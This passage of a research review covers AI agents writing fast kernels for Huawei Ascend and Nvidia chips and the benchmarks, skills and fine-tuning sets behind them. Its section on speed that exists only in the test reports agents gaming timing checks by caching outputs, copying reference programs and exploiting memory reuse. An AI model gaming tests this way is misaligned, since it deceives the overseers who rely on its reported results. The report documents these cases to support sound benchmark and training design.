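Subtracting m stops the exponentials from growing too large for the number format. The program divides the rows among 32 cores and cuts each row into tiles of at most 4,096 numbers. Each core goes through a row three times, to find m, to add up the exponentials, and then to divide and write the results. The program reserves memory with one short command per buffer and has no queues or alignment code.

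It is unclear whether a person or the model wrote this program, but the division of labour is the same either way. People supplied the language, the example programs and the translation rules. For a new operation, the model chooses the number of passes over the data and the tile length, and then writes the AscendC. The printed softmax program assumes that long rows divide evenly into tiles, so with rows of 10,000 numbers it would start reading the second row at position 12,288 instead of 10,000. The translation has to handle the leftover numbers to produce a correct kernel.

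### Correct kernels that are often slow

The researchers tested the system on 52 single-operation tasks from MultiKernelBench. Of the resulting kernels, 98.1% compiled and 90.4% gave correct results. They compared the kernels' speed with that of PyTorch's standard "eager" mode, which runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it.

| Class of operation | Kernels | Correct | At least as fast as PyTorch |
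|---|---|---|---|
| Activation (simple functions between layers) | 15 | 100% | 40.0% |
| Loss (measuring a network's error) | 7 | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Mathematics (such as running totals) | 6 | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Normalisation | 8 | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Optimiser (updating a network in training) | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Reduction (such as summing a row) | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Pooling (summarising neighbouring values) | 6 | 66.7% | 0% |
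| All | 52 | 90.4% | 46.2% |

Much of the speed in the activation, loss and optimiser classes comes from fusion. PyTorch may run several small kernels in a row, each of which reads from main memory and writes back to it, while a fused kernel combines their work and reads and writes only once. A speedup from fusion doesn't show that the model tuned any single kernel better than the engineer who wrote it, although some of the mathematics kernels did beat PyTorch through tuning. All five reduction kernels were correct, but none reached even 80% of PyTorch's speed, because fast reductions depend on controlling individual instructions, which the small language doesn't allow.

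The test also left out matrix multiplication and convolution, which account for most of the arithmetic in many networks. They use a different part of the chip with a more complicated interface, and the researchers were still working on them.

A further trial used two kernels for manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), a new method from the Chinese company DeepSeek for linking the layers of a network. The researchers wrote a plain PyTorch version of each kernel and specified the data sizes. The system produced correct kernels in a single pass, 6.6 and 3.0 times faster than PyTorch. An experienced AscendC developer then described further optimisations in ordinary language, and a model turned them into code. Within a day, the kernels were up to 15.9 and 7.2 times faster than PyTorch.

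The developer therefore made each kernel about 2.4 times faster than the system's version. This is the study's only comparison with a person working on the same kernel, and the developer had AI help and a correct kernel to start from.

### What the expert examples contribute

The researchers never ran the system without the expert examples. They compare its 90.4% with 13.0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writing AscendC directly, but the two setups differ in language, examples, translation rules and compiler feedback, so we can't tell how much the examples added. (Wu and colleagues give 2.1% for the same model, probably because their figure covers a wider range of tasks.)

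Qiu and colleagues come closer to separating these effects. Their system gives a model short expert notes, generates several kernels, tests them on a real chip and revises the best ones. The notes take up only about 800 tokens at the start and fewer than 100 when the model is tuning for speed. For a common form of normalisation called LayerNorm, they include the formula, the outline of a working kernel and a three-item checklist that begins with the 32-byte rule. They also include a formula for the tile length:

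tile length = min(memory limit / (4 × 2), D), rounded up to a multiple of 16

Here D is the row length, four buffers share the on-chip memory, and each number takes two bytes. A row of 1,000 numbers gives a tile of 1,008 numbers, which fills 63 whole blocks. The model doesn't have to work out the alignment rule, because the formula already applies it.

The researchers added these notes in stages and counted how many attempts produced a correct LayerNorm kernel:

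| What the model had | Correct attempts | Speed relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 0% | |
| A description of how the chip works | 40% | 1.12× |
| The same, plus hardware rules | 60% | 1.85× |
| The same, plus a worked example | 80% | 2.41× |
| All notes, chosen to suit each stage of the work | 90% | 2.71× |

The worked example added 20 points when combined with the earlier notes, but its effect alone is unknown. Qiu and colleagues also tried 14 simple operations that treat each number separately. The model produced valid kernels for 8 without notes, 10 with worked examples only and 12 with everything. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The full plan covered 54 operations, but the budget for model calls ran out before the roughly 40 harder ones were finished.

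Even so, the LayerNorm result strongly supports step 2. With about a page of notes, a model went from writing no correct kernels to getting nine in ten right. The gain was much larger than on the simple operations, where the model already got more than half right without help. Packages seem to help most where the model has the general skill and public examples are scarce, which fits Li and colleagues' explanation for the differences between fields in SkillsBench. But scarcity doesn't guarantee a gain. Every attempt failed, with or without notes, on an operation that adds a short row of numbers to every row of a larger table.

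Most of these notes supply information that the model lacked, so the gain isn't elicitation in the strict sense. The small language in *AscendCraft* probably both elicits existing knowledge and supplies new information. It resembles Triton, so the model can use what it already knows about planning a kernel, and the translation rules supply the AscendC facts.

### Training on other people's kernels

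Cao and colleagues trained the model further to give it the missing knowledge. They used other language models to turn Huawei's manuals and AscendC code from real projects into questions with step-by-step reasoning and answers. A real project often handles many data types and sizes at once, so the researchers split such projects into simpler pairs of host program and kernel, and kept only the examples that passed an automatic check. The raw collection, including some general reasoning problems, had 83,916 examples.

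They used this material to fine-tune Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and added lessons built from failed kernels. A last round of training taught the model to prefer kernels that passed every test over ones that compiled but gave wrong numbers. The table shows the share of kernels for which at least one attempt was correct:

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
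| Level 1 (simple arithmetic), before training | 17.4% | 48.8% | 66.7% |
| Level 1, after training | 43.3% | 93.9% | 100% |
| Level 2 (common network operations), before | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 2, after | 14.3% | 64.3% | 91.7% |
| Level 3 (matrix multiplication, sorting), before | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 3, after | 0.2% | 1.7% | 16.7% |

The Level 2 figures illustrate the arithmetic behind step 3. Training raised the chance of success on one attempt from zero to about 14%, and ten attempts per kernel raised the share solved to 64%. That share would have been 79% if every kernel had the same 14% chance, but some kernels are much harder than others.

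Gao and colleagues point out that each task in part of the test uses a single fixed data size, so a kernel that works for no other size can still pass. Cao and colleagues measured speed against Huawei's own optimised kernels, a demanding standard. The trained model's working kernels averaged 0.61 times the speed of Huawei's on Level 1 and 1.86 times on Level 2. The model had no working Level 3 kernels fast enough to register a speed-up.

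People supplied far more than a page of notes in this case, because the reasoning that language models wrote was about manuals and kernels that engineers had produced over years. When the researchers trained a smaller model with parts of the data missing, leaving out the kernel code hurt performance most, and the manuals helped less. The result supports the claim that expert knowledge closes the gap, but not the claim that only a small amount is needed.

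### Lessons from taking kernels apart

Wu and colleagues built a system to find out why good kernels are fast without asking the people who wrote them. The system, which uses the model DeepSeek-V3.2, takes a fast kernel and removes one optimisation at a time. If the altered kernel still gives correct results but runs more slowly, the optimisation must have been useful, so the system stores it in a shared bank with a description of the problem it solves, the conditions in which it applies and the change to the code.

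One such lesson came from a kernel that limits numbers to a given range. Its engineers handled the last, incomplete tile inside the main loop. When the system moved that work into separate code, the running time rose from 56 to 75 microseconds. The system later applied the lesson to an unrelated kernel that enlarges three-dimensional images, and cut its running time from 156 to 145 microseconds. Without the lesson, a model that was told exactly where the delay was found an equally fast version once in 100 attempts. Giving the model Huawei's best-practice guide didn't improve that rate.

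Expert systems were limited by the need for experts to explain their rules. Here the engineers didn't have to explain their rule, because the system could recover it from code that followed it.

After consulting the bank to rewrite a kernel, the system searches for better tile sizes and other host settings. Wu and colleagues tried it on 101 working kernels from Huawei's public collection, running 230 tests per kernel at about two minutes each. The average speed-up was 1.21 times. Rewriting kernels gave 1.16 with the bank and 1.09 without it, so the lessons provided a modest part of the gain. Most of the benefit went to a minority of kernels. About 47% didn't get faster, and 10% became more than twice as fast. The 13 most complex kernels gained most, averaging 1.89 times, against 1.45 for OpenEvolve, a general program for evolving code.

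The system wrote its lessons from working kernels that people supplied. This is a limited form of step 4, because the system produced a useful knowledge package but needed expert work as its source. It later improved the same 101 kernels it had drawn the lessons from, so the gain on a new collection might be smaller.

### How close the kernels come to the limit

Beating a library that has to work for everyone is only partial evidence for step 3. Gao and colleagues therefore also calculate a theoretical limit for each test case. A kernel uses several parts of the chip at once, some to compute and some to move data. Even with perfect overlap, it can't finish before the busiest part does. The limit is the shortest such time that any design could achieve:

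T_limit = min over designs of (max over parts of the chip of the time that part needs)

Each kernel is scored out of 100, with 50 points for speed, 30 for correctness and 20 for compiling. It earns 25 of the speed points if it is as fast as the existing library and all 50 if it reaches the limit.

*CANNBot-CAKE* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer Huawei system on this benchmark's 53 operations in October 2026. The system can use more than thirty skills, a library of optimisations drawn from production kernels, and a shared wiki of lessons from earlier runs. All 53 kernels compiled, and they passed all 1,060 public test cases and 98.28% of the 4,240 hidden ones. Their average speed was 1.334 times the baseline's. These figures take the best result for each operation across several versions of the benchmark, so a single run would probably do worse. Still, correctness on Ascend is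 less of an obstacle than it was in 2025.

The system has more room to improve on speed than on correctness. It scored 79.31 on the public cases. Every kernel was correct, so 50 of those points came from compiling and correctness, and the other 29.31 came from speed. If the benchmark still uses the scale that Gao and colleagues described in July, kernels as fast as the library's would have earned 25 points for speed, and perfect ones 50. On that scale, the system has passed the library but is well short of the theoretical limit. That limit may be out of reach for any real kernel, and nobody has measured how close a specialist would come with the same budget.

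One of the system's longer runs also shows how a verifier can give misleading results. The operation was new and had no official kernel to compare with. Over 20 rounds and 1,037 model calls, the system cut the total running time from 1,452 to 776 microseconds, which was still on average 12.6 times the calculated minimum. The first version submitted for official grading failed 12 of 20 cases. The system had been testing on a different chip model, where a mismatch between the host program's memory calculations and the kernel's hadn't shown up.

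The shared wiki is meant to make each kernel easier to write than the last. An agent records what went wrong and what fixed it, and people review the entries before later agents can rely on them. But Pan and colleagues have not yet compared the system with and without the wiki, so it is unknown whether lessons from one kernel speed up work on the next.

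## Writing fast code for Nvidia chips

Nvidia's chips are a harder test of step 3 than Huawei's because specialists have spent years tuning public libraries for them. Programmers write Nvidia kernels in CUDA, the company's extension of C++, or in simpler languages such as Triton. Models have learned more CUDA than AscendC, but *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts CUDA's share of pre-training data below 0.01%, so models still have a lot to learn.

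### The same models with more support

The usual test is *KernelBench*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab. A model receives a plain PyTorch program, ranging from a single operation to a small network, and must write a faster version. A verifier runs both programs on random inputs, checks that their outputs match and compares their running times.

At first, even the best kernel from any model on each task gave an average speed-up of only 1.05 times, less than that from torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimiser. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) reports that the average rose to 1.81 times when three of the same models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) had a better scaffold and many more attempts.

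These averages are geometric means, each the nth root of the product of n speed-ups. For example, speed-ups of 4 and 1 average √(4 × 1) = 2. When no attempt beat the original program, METR kept the original and counted a speed-up of 1, so failures never pulled the average below 1.

The scaffold ran eight attempts at a time. Whenever one finished, the scaffold picked an earlier attempt or the original program, favoring faster ones, and the model tried to improve it. Each model made 300 attempts per task, except o1, which made 40 because it cost eight times as much. The models had documentation for Triton and CUDA. METR spent about four engineer-weeks on the project and up to $35 per agent, compared with about $1 in the original study.

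Most of the difference between the speedups of 1.05 and 1.81 is probably an elicitation gap. But METR also changed the test by removing 45 of the 250 tasks, adding 14 harder ones modelled on recent AI systems, and timing the kernels differently. Some of the removed tasks had trivial answers. One type asked for the mean of a softmax, whose n outputs always add up to one, so a program could return 1/n without computing the softmax. Removing such tasks should have lowered the average if it had any effect, which supports METR's view that the scaffold and better prompts caused most of the improvement.

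METR did not measure how much the scaffold, the documentation and the extra attempts each contributed. Speed was still rising after 200 to 300 attempts, as we would expect from step 3. People contributed mostly a search procedure and public manuals, with little advice about particular kernels, so their help was closer to elicitation in the strict sense than Qiu and colleagues' notes on Huawei chips were.

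The agents did not perform at expert level, however. KernelBench has no human scores, and its starting programs are much easier to beat than tuned CUDA. METR judged its agents' kernels less sophisticated than the best open ones, and the agents failed to adapt FlashAttention 2, a well-known kernel written by human experts, to new constraints. The agents were cheaper than human engineers, who often earn thousands of dollars per kernel. Optimising a task with o3-mini paid for itself once the program had run for about 27 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

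### A skill written by a strong model for weaker ones

A year later, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, tried a much smaller package. In *We got Claude to teach open models how to write CUDA kernels!* (2026), its staff worked through a kernel with Claude Opus 4.5, which needed their instructions, checks and links to documentation to finish. A model could then turn the record of the session into a skill. The tutorial's example skill has an instruction file of about 520 tokens.

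The file covers project layout, configuration and facts about the H100. For example, the chip's "compute capability" is 9.0, which the compiler needs, and programs should align its shared memory to 128 bytes. According to Hugging Face's follow-up, *Custom Kernels for All from Codex and Claude*, the package also covers when to use shared memory instead of registers, the chip's fastest storage, and how to connect a kernel to PyTorch. An engineer could find all this in manuals, but it might take hours.

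Kimi-K2-Thinking, an open Chinese model, became more accurate and used fewer tokens with the skill. Opus 4.5 was equally accurate with or without the skill but used more tokens with it. OpenAI's gpt-oss, another open model, did not improve, and Hugging Face suggested regenerating the skill for it. The conference organiser AI Engineer's summary of a later talk by Hugging Face's Burtenshaw lists gpt-oss as slightly less accurate with the skill, and Anthropic's small Haiku model as improving, like Kimi. The tutorial also shows a sample run in which GLM-4.7-Flash, a model small enough to run locally, improves from 40% to 85%.

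These percentages do not measure how well the models write kernels. Opus wrote the test cases too. In the samples, one question asks for an H100 configuration file, and the answer passes if it contains "9.0". Another asks for a basic kernel and checks for the name of a standard CUDA file. A model can therefore pass by copying a number from the skill, even if its kernel is slow or does not run.

The experiment is more useful as evidence about which models benefit from a skill. Opus was no more accurate with a skill that recorded its own work, much as the agents in SkillsBench did not benefit from skills they wrote themselves. Weaker models could use the same skill to do some of what Opus could already do. That makes expertise cheaper to deploy but does not raise the best available performance, and people had guided the session that produced the expertise.

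### Training on measured speed

METR had found signs that training could fix more of the weakness. When it fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,200 of its agents' best kernels, the model closed almost all of its gap to o3-mini on the new, harder tasks, though there were only 14. Dai and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University went much further, training a model by reinforcement learning and basing the reward on the measured speed of its kernels.

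Reinforcement learning needs many tasks but no example solutions, which helps because expert kernels are expensive to write. The researchers collected operations from two widely used Python libraries, and a language model combined up to five of them into each new task. Most of the final tasks had two. Combining operations creates a new problem because the model being trained can fuse them into one kernel. The researchers kept tasks that ran reliably, gave different outputs for different inputs and took between 1 and 100 milliseconds. They also removed any that closely resembled a KernelBench task, which left 6,000.

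People wrote down their expertise in a long skill that the agent had throughout its work. The skill's routine is to profile the PyTorch program, write the kernel, compile and test it, and repeat until the kernel runs at least 5% faster than torch.compile's version. The skill also ranks possible improvements. Fusing operations and reusing data in fast memory come first, with an expected effect above 50%, followed by better use of the hardware and then fine adjustments. It also includes lists of common errors and their fixes, and a profiler to find the slow parts.

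The reward r depends on the kernel's running time t, which the system compares with PyTorch's eager mode and with torch.compile:

- r = −1 if the kernel gives wrong results
- r = 1 if it is correct but not clearly faster than eager mode
- r = 2 if it is clearly faster than eager mode only
- r = 3 if it is clearly faster than both

A kernel is "clearly faster" than a baseline if it runs in less than 95% of the baseline's time. The researchers chose not to use the speed-up itself as the reward because it would favour easy tasks, where a simple change can make a program many times faster. When they tested it, the trained model beat torch.compile on 60.4% of tasks, compared with 96.8% for the reward they chose.

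| Model on KernelBench | Correct kernels | Faster than torch.compile | Average speed relative to torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6, before training | 74.0% | 27.2% | 0.69× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.2% | 66.4% | 1.46× |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 69.6% | 1.42× |
| CUDA Agent (Seed1.6 after training) | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11× |

The headline figures of 100%, 100% and 92% for KernelBench's three levels are the shares of tasks on which the trained model's kernel beat torch.compile, though they are mistakenly called speed-ups in one sentence of the paper. The detailed results give shares of 97%, 100% and 90%, with average speed-ups of 1.87, 2.80 and 1.52 times. The averages include only the fastest correct kernel from each run.

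All the models worked in the same agent loop, but Seed1.6's correct kernels were still slower on average than torch.compile's, so good instructions were evidently not enough for it. Training supplied most of what it lacked. Dai and colleagues never tested the loop without the skill, so the skill's own contribution is unknown.

One example shows why plain PyTorch is a weak baseline. The program builds a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix that is zero except on its diagonal, then multiplies it by another matrix of the same size. Ordinary matrix multiplication would take 4,096³ multiplications, about 69 billion. Since the zeros contribute nothing, multiplying each row of the other matrix by one number gives the same result in 4,096², about 17 million. The trained model used this shortcut. An expert would too, and would probably never have written the original program. Beating torch.compile means more because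 skilled engineers built it, but torch.compile has to optimise any program automatically and does not get 200 turns to work on one.

### A contest against a tuned library

FlashInfer, a library of kernels for running language models, is much harder to beat. *FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes its developers' test system, which connects kernel generation to testing and deployment. A contest based on this system drew 245 submissions at MLSys 2026, a conference on machine-learning systems.

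Teams wrote kernels for Nvidia's B200 chip in three tracks. One covered mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Another covered DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which the model uses only the most relevant earlier tokens. The third covered Gated DeltaNet, which carries a running summary from token to token. In full-agent mode, teams submitted an agent that had to write the kernel from start to finish. In agent-assisted mode, people could work with agents and submit the resulting code.

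Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, give the score for a kernel as

S = c × (1/W) × Σ (b_w / ℓ_w)

where W is the number of test workloads, b_w is the baseline's time on workload w and ℓ_w is the new kernel's time. The factor c is 1 if every result is correct and 0 otherwise, so one wrong answer loses everything. Averaging ratios in this way favours large gains on small jobs. Suppose a kernel cuts one workload from 10 to 1 microseconds and leaves another at 1,000. Its score is (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5, but the total time falls by less than 1%.

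The teams' accounts differ on the baseline. Shui and colleagues name FlashInfer, while Shin, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, cite contest rules that measured Gated DeltaNet against a "simple reference implementation". Their official score was 1.58. Judging by Shui and colleagues' timings, kernels as fast as theirs would be thousands of times faster than the plain PyTorch version, so the PyTorch version cannot have been the reference.

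### What the people contributed

Shui and colleagues, at Baidu, wrote skills that mostly describe how to run an optimisation project. The agent must inspect existing kernels before writing its own, group the workloads by size, and profile each group to find what limits its speed. It then tests one idea at a time against the current best kernel, records failures so later rounds don't repeat them, and keeps a change only if the whole set of workloads improves. The skills also list features of the B200 worth trying. The team chose the reference code, including kernels from DeepSeek and Nvidia. When progress stopped, they switched between GPT and Claude models or moved to another programming language.

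They also ran LoongFlow, an automatic search system, on the same five kernels, and measured both sets locally. These figures compare average running times, so they are not official scores:

| Kernel | Speed relative to FlashInfer, with human help | Speed relative to FlashInfer, automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 29.68× | 14.54× |
| Choosing tokens for sparse attention | 18.05× | 3.81× |
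| Gated DeltaNet, reading a prompt | 13.70× | 1.03× |
| Mixture of experts | 1.62× | 0.27× |
| Gated DeltaNet, generating text | 1.12× | 0.83× |

Results were better with human help every time, but the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from that help. The automatic system was a different program, and its searches ran for only 10 to 40 rounds.

Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, had more success with automation. On the Gated DeltaNet track, their full-agent entry won its mode and their agent-assisted entry came second in the other. The judges ranked the modes separately, so the results don't show which kernel was faster. No person wrote or edited any kernel code. In the assisted mode, people gave the agents short directions, such as to use the chip's circuits for matrix multiplication. The agent in the full-agent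 mode got no such directions, but it still had a profiler, a library of skills for programming the chip and a fixed order of work, from a correct Triton version to a faster CUDA one.

Agents also wrote all the code in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team from the Chinese company Intellifusion. The agents used about 1.9 billion tokens on three kernels, and people did not review the result. People did intervene when the search stalled. The agents kept making small adjustments after these had stopped helping, abandoned good changes because of unrelated bugs, and searched too little for outside examples. Luo and colleagues conclude that limited knowledge of the field can be enough to redirect the agents.

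Shin and colleagues' entry is a good example of a search that needed a new direction. Gated DeltaNet updates its running summary S for each token according to

S′ = gS + kδᵀ

where g controls how much of the old summary survives and kδᵀ adds the new token's contribution. Each update needs the result of the previous one, so the obvious program goes through a prompt token by token. The team and its agents made that program much faster. In their own tests, three rounds of changes took it from 34,280 to 2,110 microseconds, and later adjustments brought no reliable gain. The workloads changed during the project, so these times do not compare with the official ones.

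Leading teams had changed the calculation itself. They divided the prompt into chunks, worked out algebraically how a whole chunk would change the summary, and computed that change with large matrix multiplications, which the chip does very quickly. Shin and colleagues' kernel took about 239 microseconds to read a prompt in the official test. The winning agent-assisted team's kernel took about 61, according to its public records, and the third-placed team reported 52. It is unclear whether people or agents introduced the idea in those two entries. In Shin and colleagues' work, a good verifier and many attempts had improved a slow method without replacing it. A sentence from an expert could help more in that situation than another thousand attempts.

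### Which experts the entries beat

The best-supported claim to have surpassed experts comes from the mixture-of-experts track. Luo and colleagues' kernel ran 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer's in the official evaluation, and the best agent-assisted entry reached 1.68. Luo's team was ineligible for a prize under rules connected with US export controls. The small difference in speed is weak evidence about how humans compare with machines, since the agent-assisted entry also came from people working with agents.

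FlashInfer is a harder baseline than the PyTorch library AscendCraft was compared with, because its developers tune it for speed on these operations. But like PyTorch, it is a general library, whereas contestants knew the chip and the workloads in advance. The gains also depended on how well the library was already optimized. Shui and colleagues gained only 12% on text generation with Gated DeltaNet, where they found the library's kernel already strong.

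Luo and colleagues' most striking local result came partly from a shortcut. Their kernel for choosing tokens ran 1,101 times as fast as the PyTorch version, while FlashInfer's ran 52 times as fast. The operation scores earlier tokens and picks the best 2,048. In 69 of the 128 workloads, there were no more than 2,048 to choose from, so the kernel could take them all without scoring any. The shortcut is legitimate, and an engineer who knew the workloads could have used it too. But the contest had no team working without AI, and nobody gave a FlashInfer specialist the same workloads and a few weeks to tune for them. Beating an expert-tuned general library is a real achievement, but it doesn't show that the entries would beat FlashInfer's developers at the same job.

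### Speed that exists only in the test

Agents have found many ways to improve a kernel's measured time without improving the kernel, so timing is a less reliable verifier than it looks. In early runs, Luo and colleagues' agents reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 times on the mixture-of-experts kernel. The test repeatedly used the same input at the same place in memory, and an agent had made the kernel save its outputs. The kernel calculated the answer once and then returned the saved copy, which passed every correctness check. The researchers told every agent not to reuse results between runs or rely on recognising an input. Where a saved result would be useful in practice, the agent had to report times with and without it.

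Other loopholes are simpler. Developers of *Kevin* (2025), a model trained by reinforcement learning to write CUDA, found it copying the reference program instead of writing a kernel, and added fixed rules to catch this. METR removed a result that was far too fast, and believed that the program had requested blank memory and received the block that still held the correct answer. Dai and colleagues also cite Sakana AI's 2025 AI CUDA Engineer, for which the company reported a median speed-up of 1.34 times over ordinary PyTorch across 250 tasks. A critic timed one of its kernels, which was supposedly 150 times faster, and found it three times slower.

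To prevent cheating in their own training, Dai and colleagues locked the files that test and time the kernels, blocked calls to PyTorch's ready-made versions, checked each kernel on five random inputs and denied the agent web access. These measures matter more in training than in a single search, because rewarding a model for cheating teaches it to cheat again.

Some false speed-ups involve no cheating. On a rented B200, Shin and colleagues' kernel for generating text took 14.8 microseconds and FlashInfer's took 29.3, an apparent speed-up of 1.98 times. In an official B200 test, their kernel took 8.12 microseconds and FlashInfer's took 6.55, so theirs ran at only 0.80 times the library's speed. The change of set-up had sped up FlashInfer's kernel much more than theirs. Timing is even less reliable for very short tasks, because the time needed to start a kernel can mask the time it spends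 computing. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, therefore enlarged the tasks, which lengthened one simple operation from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

People still have to look for what the rules miss. On Manifund's *KernelBench* page, the developer of an independent kernel benchmark says they publish the full record of every run and audit it for reward hacking, with a judge's help, before a result can count. Several impressive wins failed that audit. The developer also reports how many tokens each result took, since a 15-fold speed-up is a different achievement at 800,000 tokens than at 100,000.

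Thorough checks take a lot of time on the chip, however, and a search has to check every candidate. Shui and colleagues used three random trials per workload while their agents worked. After they submitted their kernel for choosing tokens, further tests exposed rare errors at the boundary between tokens it should keep and tokens it should drop. They now save long tests for suspicious or important cases.

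## Training on about a thousand chosen examples

An agent that relies on a skill has to load it again for every job. Developers can avoid this by training the knowledge into the model, as Dai and colleagues did with their 6,000 kernel tasks. Other researchers have greatly improved models with only about a thousand examples. They take this as evidence for step 1, because so few examples could hardly have taught the models much new knowledge.

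### What fine-tuning changes

A fine-tuning example consists of a prompt and a good response. The training program runs both through the model and adjusts the weights, the model's internal numbers, so that each token of the response becomes more likely given the text before it. It does this by reducing

loss = −Σ log p(t)

where the sum covers the response's tokens and p(t) is the probability the model gave to token t. The program usually goes through the whole set several times. Since the same weights produce every answer, an example about cooking can also change how the model answers a question about tax.

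A thousand examples can't contain many new facts. The s1 set described below has 4.7 million tokens, whereas pre-training covers trillions. But a small set can change which kind of response the model tends to give. Pre-training data includes questions followed by good answers, bad answers, jokes and more questions. A few hundred consistent examples may be enough to make the model tend to give the good answers.

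### LIMA

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LIMA* by training LLaMa, a pre-trained model from Meta with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 examples. Of these, 600 came from Stack Exchange and wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200. From Stack Exchange they took popular questions whose best answer had a score of at least 10, and they dropped answers that were very short, very long or in the first person. The prompts varied widely, but the responses all had the tone of a helpful assistant.

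Crowd workers then compared responses to 300 new prompts. They tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model trained on 52,000 examples from an earlier project, Alpaca. They rated LIMA's response as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

Making a smaller model's training set up to 16 times larger did not improve its replies, but filtering the training answers for quality raised the average rating of its replies by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 conversations to the original 1,000 examples, which included none, raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45.2% to 76.1%.

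Zhou and colleagues explained these results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, under which a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and later training teaches it which style of response to use. This is a strong version of step 1, but they tested it mostly on everyday requests, where style matters a lot.

### s1 and LIMO

Competition mathematics is a harder test because a pleasant tone doesn't improve the score. Two teams tried it in early 2025, both starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

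For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They discarded badly formatted questions and any that the base model or a smaller model from the same family could already solve, which left 24,496. From these they chose 1,000 questions across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

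They tested the trained model on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), MATH500 (500 competition math problems), and GPQA Diamond (198 doctoral-level science questions).

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 chosen examples | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
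| All 59,000 examples | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

Training on the full set gave about the same results as training on the chosen thousand, with a difference of one problem on AIME, but took 394 chip-hours instead of 7. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning made it continue, which raised its AIME score to 56.7%.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) were more selective in *LIMO*. They began with tens of millions of problems, removed those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, and then kept only those that much stronger models often failed to solve, leaving 817. They collected solutions from official answer keys, human experts and several models, discarded the wrong ones, and from the rest chose those with clear steps and frequent checking.

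| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16.5% | 79.4% | 49.9% |
| NuminaMath, 100,000 examples | 6.5% | 59.2% | 32.3% |
| OpenThoughts, 114,000 examples | 50.2% | 80.6% | 58.3% |
| LIMO, 817 examples | 57.1% | 94.8% | 72.8% |

The base model scores ten points lower on AIME here than in the s1 table, probably because the teams ran the test differently, so small differences between the two studies mean little. The gains are much too large for differences in testing to explain. Training on the NuminaMath set made the model worse, which suggests that the set was a weak comparison. OpenThoughts should be a stronger one because it came from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model.

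### Why so few examples might be enough

Ye and colleagues argue that the base model already contains the mathematical knowledge and that the examples teach it to use that knowledge. Two of their experiments support this. In one, they trained Qwen1.5-32B, an older model of the same size, on the same 817 examples, and it reached only 10.0% on AIME. Its developers had pre-trained it on poorer data, especially in mathematics and code, so it had less knowledge for the examples to bring out.

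They also sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels of quality and trained a model on each. The model trained on the tersest solutions wrote about 230 tokens per answer. The one trained on the best solutions wrote about 5,290 and scored about 15 points higher on AIME. Much of what the examples taught was therefore to work at length and check each step.

### One training example

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the training set to a single problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They filled each training batch with copies of that problem and used reinforcement learning to reward solutions that ended in the right answer. The small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500, the same score it reached with 1,209 problems.

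A problem doesn't have to be hard to have this effect. Another problem that worked well as the only example uses the formula P = kAV³ for the wind's pressure on a sail, where A is the sail's area and V is the wind's speed. A pressure of 4 pounds on 2 square feet at 8 miles per hour gives k = 4/(2 × 8³) = 1/256. For 32 pounds on 4 square feet, V³ = 32 × 256/4 = 2,048, so V is about 12.7. The answer key gave 12.8, so the reward favoured a slightly wrong answer. Before any training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts, so the example can't have taught it the method.

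Almost any other problem worked too, except ones the model rarely solved. The arithmetic in step 3 explains the exception, because training has almost nothing to reinforce when the model almost never succeeds.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement, whether from one example or the full set, to the model learning to format its answers properly. Encouraging more varied output, with no reward for correct answers, still raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points. This is elicitation in the strict sense, but it also means that the starting score of 36.0% greatly understated the model's ability.

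### Test questions that the model had already seen

A model may also improve on a test because it has memorised the questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. The model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these unfinished questions. For Meta's Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none word for word.

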